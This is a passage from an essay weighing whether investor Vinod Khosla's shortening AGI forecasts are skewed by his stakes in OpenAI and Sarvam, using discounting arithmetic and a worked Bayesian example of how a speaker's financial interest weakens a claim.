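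Khosla Ventures has backed Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that builds AI models for Indian languages. Khosla told Rajvanshi in 2024 that India would have its own model, and that his firm was the first to invest in the idea of national models. If the Indian government offered free AI doctors and tutors through Aadhaar, as he recommends, it could become a very large customer for a company like Sarvam.

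### The conflict of interest

The objection is that Khosla gains when people believe AGI is near. If his firm still owns 1 percent of OpenAI, each $100 billion increase in its valuation is worth $1 billion to the firm and its investors. Startups that sell AI workers also find customers more easily when employers think the technology is almost ready.

The predicted date also affects how much investors will pay for future profits. An investor who wants a 15 percent annual return would pay 76 cents today for a dollar expected in two years, but only six cents for a dollar expected in 20. The same profits are therefore worth about 12 times as much today if they are expected in two years rather than 20.

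People raised this objection long before he invested in OpenAI. HealthWorks Collective, a health care blog, wrote that "a VC hyping his portfolio companies" was behind the exciting vision in his essay about doctors. Khosla had disclosed in the essay that he was an investor in Jawbone, which went out of business in 2017. He expected its wristband to collect more data about his movements than a psychiatrist could use.

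Khosla's defenders can reply that he held these views before they were profitable. In Xconomy's *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)*, he said he first looked at health care as possible non-profit work in India, and concluded that no budget could train enough doctors there. When he invested in OpenAI, it was a nonprofit with no clear way to make money. He invested twice as much as he had in any other first investment in 40 years, and sent his own investors a letter apologizing for how "foolhardy" it looked. He exaggerated when he told Rajvanshi that nobody was talking about investing in AI then, but few investors would have accepted those terms.

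This is good evidence that Khosla believes what he says, but he was just as sincere about biofuels, and lost a great deal of his own money on KiOR. Overconfidence is probably a bigger danger here than dishonesty. People invest in technologies they already believe in, and having billions of dollars at stake then gives them a strong reason to keep believing.

Khosla's financial interest can't fully explain why his forecast shortened, because he had much the same interest when he gave a longer one. In March 2023, he told Semafor that it would take 25 years for AI to be capable of 80 percent of jobs. He already owned his OpenAI stake by then, and ChatGPT had made AI a fashionable investment. By July 2025, he was predicting five years.

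A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker has a financial interest in it, because the speaker might make it whether or not it was true. The interest doesn't make the claim false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AGI is two years away. If Khosla would predict this 95 percent of the time when it was true and 90 percent of the time when it was false, his prediction should raise the listener's estimate only to about 31 percent. The same prediction from a forecaster who would make it 80 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false should raise the estimate to about 63 percent.

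Those percentages are made up, but Khosla is probably closer to the first case. He has been enthusiastic about AI since at least 2012, whether it was improving slowly or quickly. His move from 25 years to five is more informative than his enthusiasm because it shows that he responds to events. But many forecasters without his holdings also shortened their timelines over the same period, for reasons anyone can check.
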